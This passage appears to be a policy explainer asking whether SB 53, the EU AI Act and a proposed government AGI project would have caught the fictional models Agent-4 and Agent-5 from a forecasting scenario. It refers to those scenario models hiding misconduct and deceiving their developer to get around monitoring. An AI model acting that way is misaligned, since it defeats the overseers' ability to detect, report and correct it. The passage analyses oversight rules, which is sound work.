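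Some AI laws and proposals have features of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act gave the European Commission new enforcement powers in August 2026. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a US government AI project, including regular reports. The table shows whether each would have led to an examination of Agent-5 before the end of 2027.

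| Arrangement | What sets it off | Would it have reached Agent-5 in time? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, published report on a new model | Release to outside users | Perhaps in December, when officials got access |
| SB 53, summary of risks from a company's internal use | Normally every three months | Only if the date fell in November or December |
| SB 53, report of a serious incident | The company discovers one | No, because Agent-5 hides its misconduct |
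| EU AI Act, evaluation of a model | The Commission decides to investigate | Doubtful, as Agent-5 was not on sale in Europe |
| Proposed government project, scheduled reports | Regular intervals | Depends on the interval |

SB 53 might have done more about Agent-4. Its definition of a serious incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenBrain's researchers had evidence of similar behavior in September 2027. The company would have had 15 days to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services, so some officials could have known before the leak. But OpenBrain could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive, as its executives do in the scenario. The law also keeps these reports confidential.

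Plan A goes much further. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes its call for AI companies to open up their research, because people could then learn which kinds of research are dangerous and stop doing them. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the plan's authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They have since published tentative proposals for domestic regulation, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

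Automatic checks depend on inspectors who can understand what they are inspecting. An inspection scheduled for September 2027, when Agent-3 could still catch Agent-4, would have been far more useful than many inspections in 2028.

Politicians can also repeal such rules or cut their funding, and a contented public might not object. A rule that sets the default outcome may be harder to get around, because it applies at the moment of decision. Six of the ten members of the Oversight Committee voted to keep using Agent-4. If continuing had required seven votes, the same vote would have taken it out of use.
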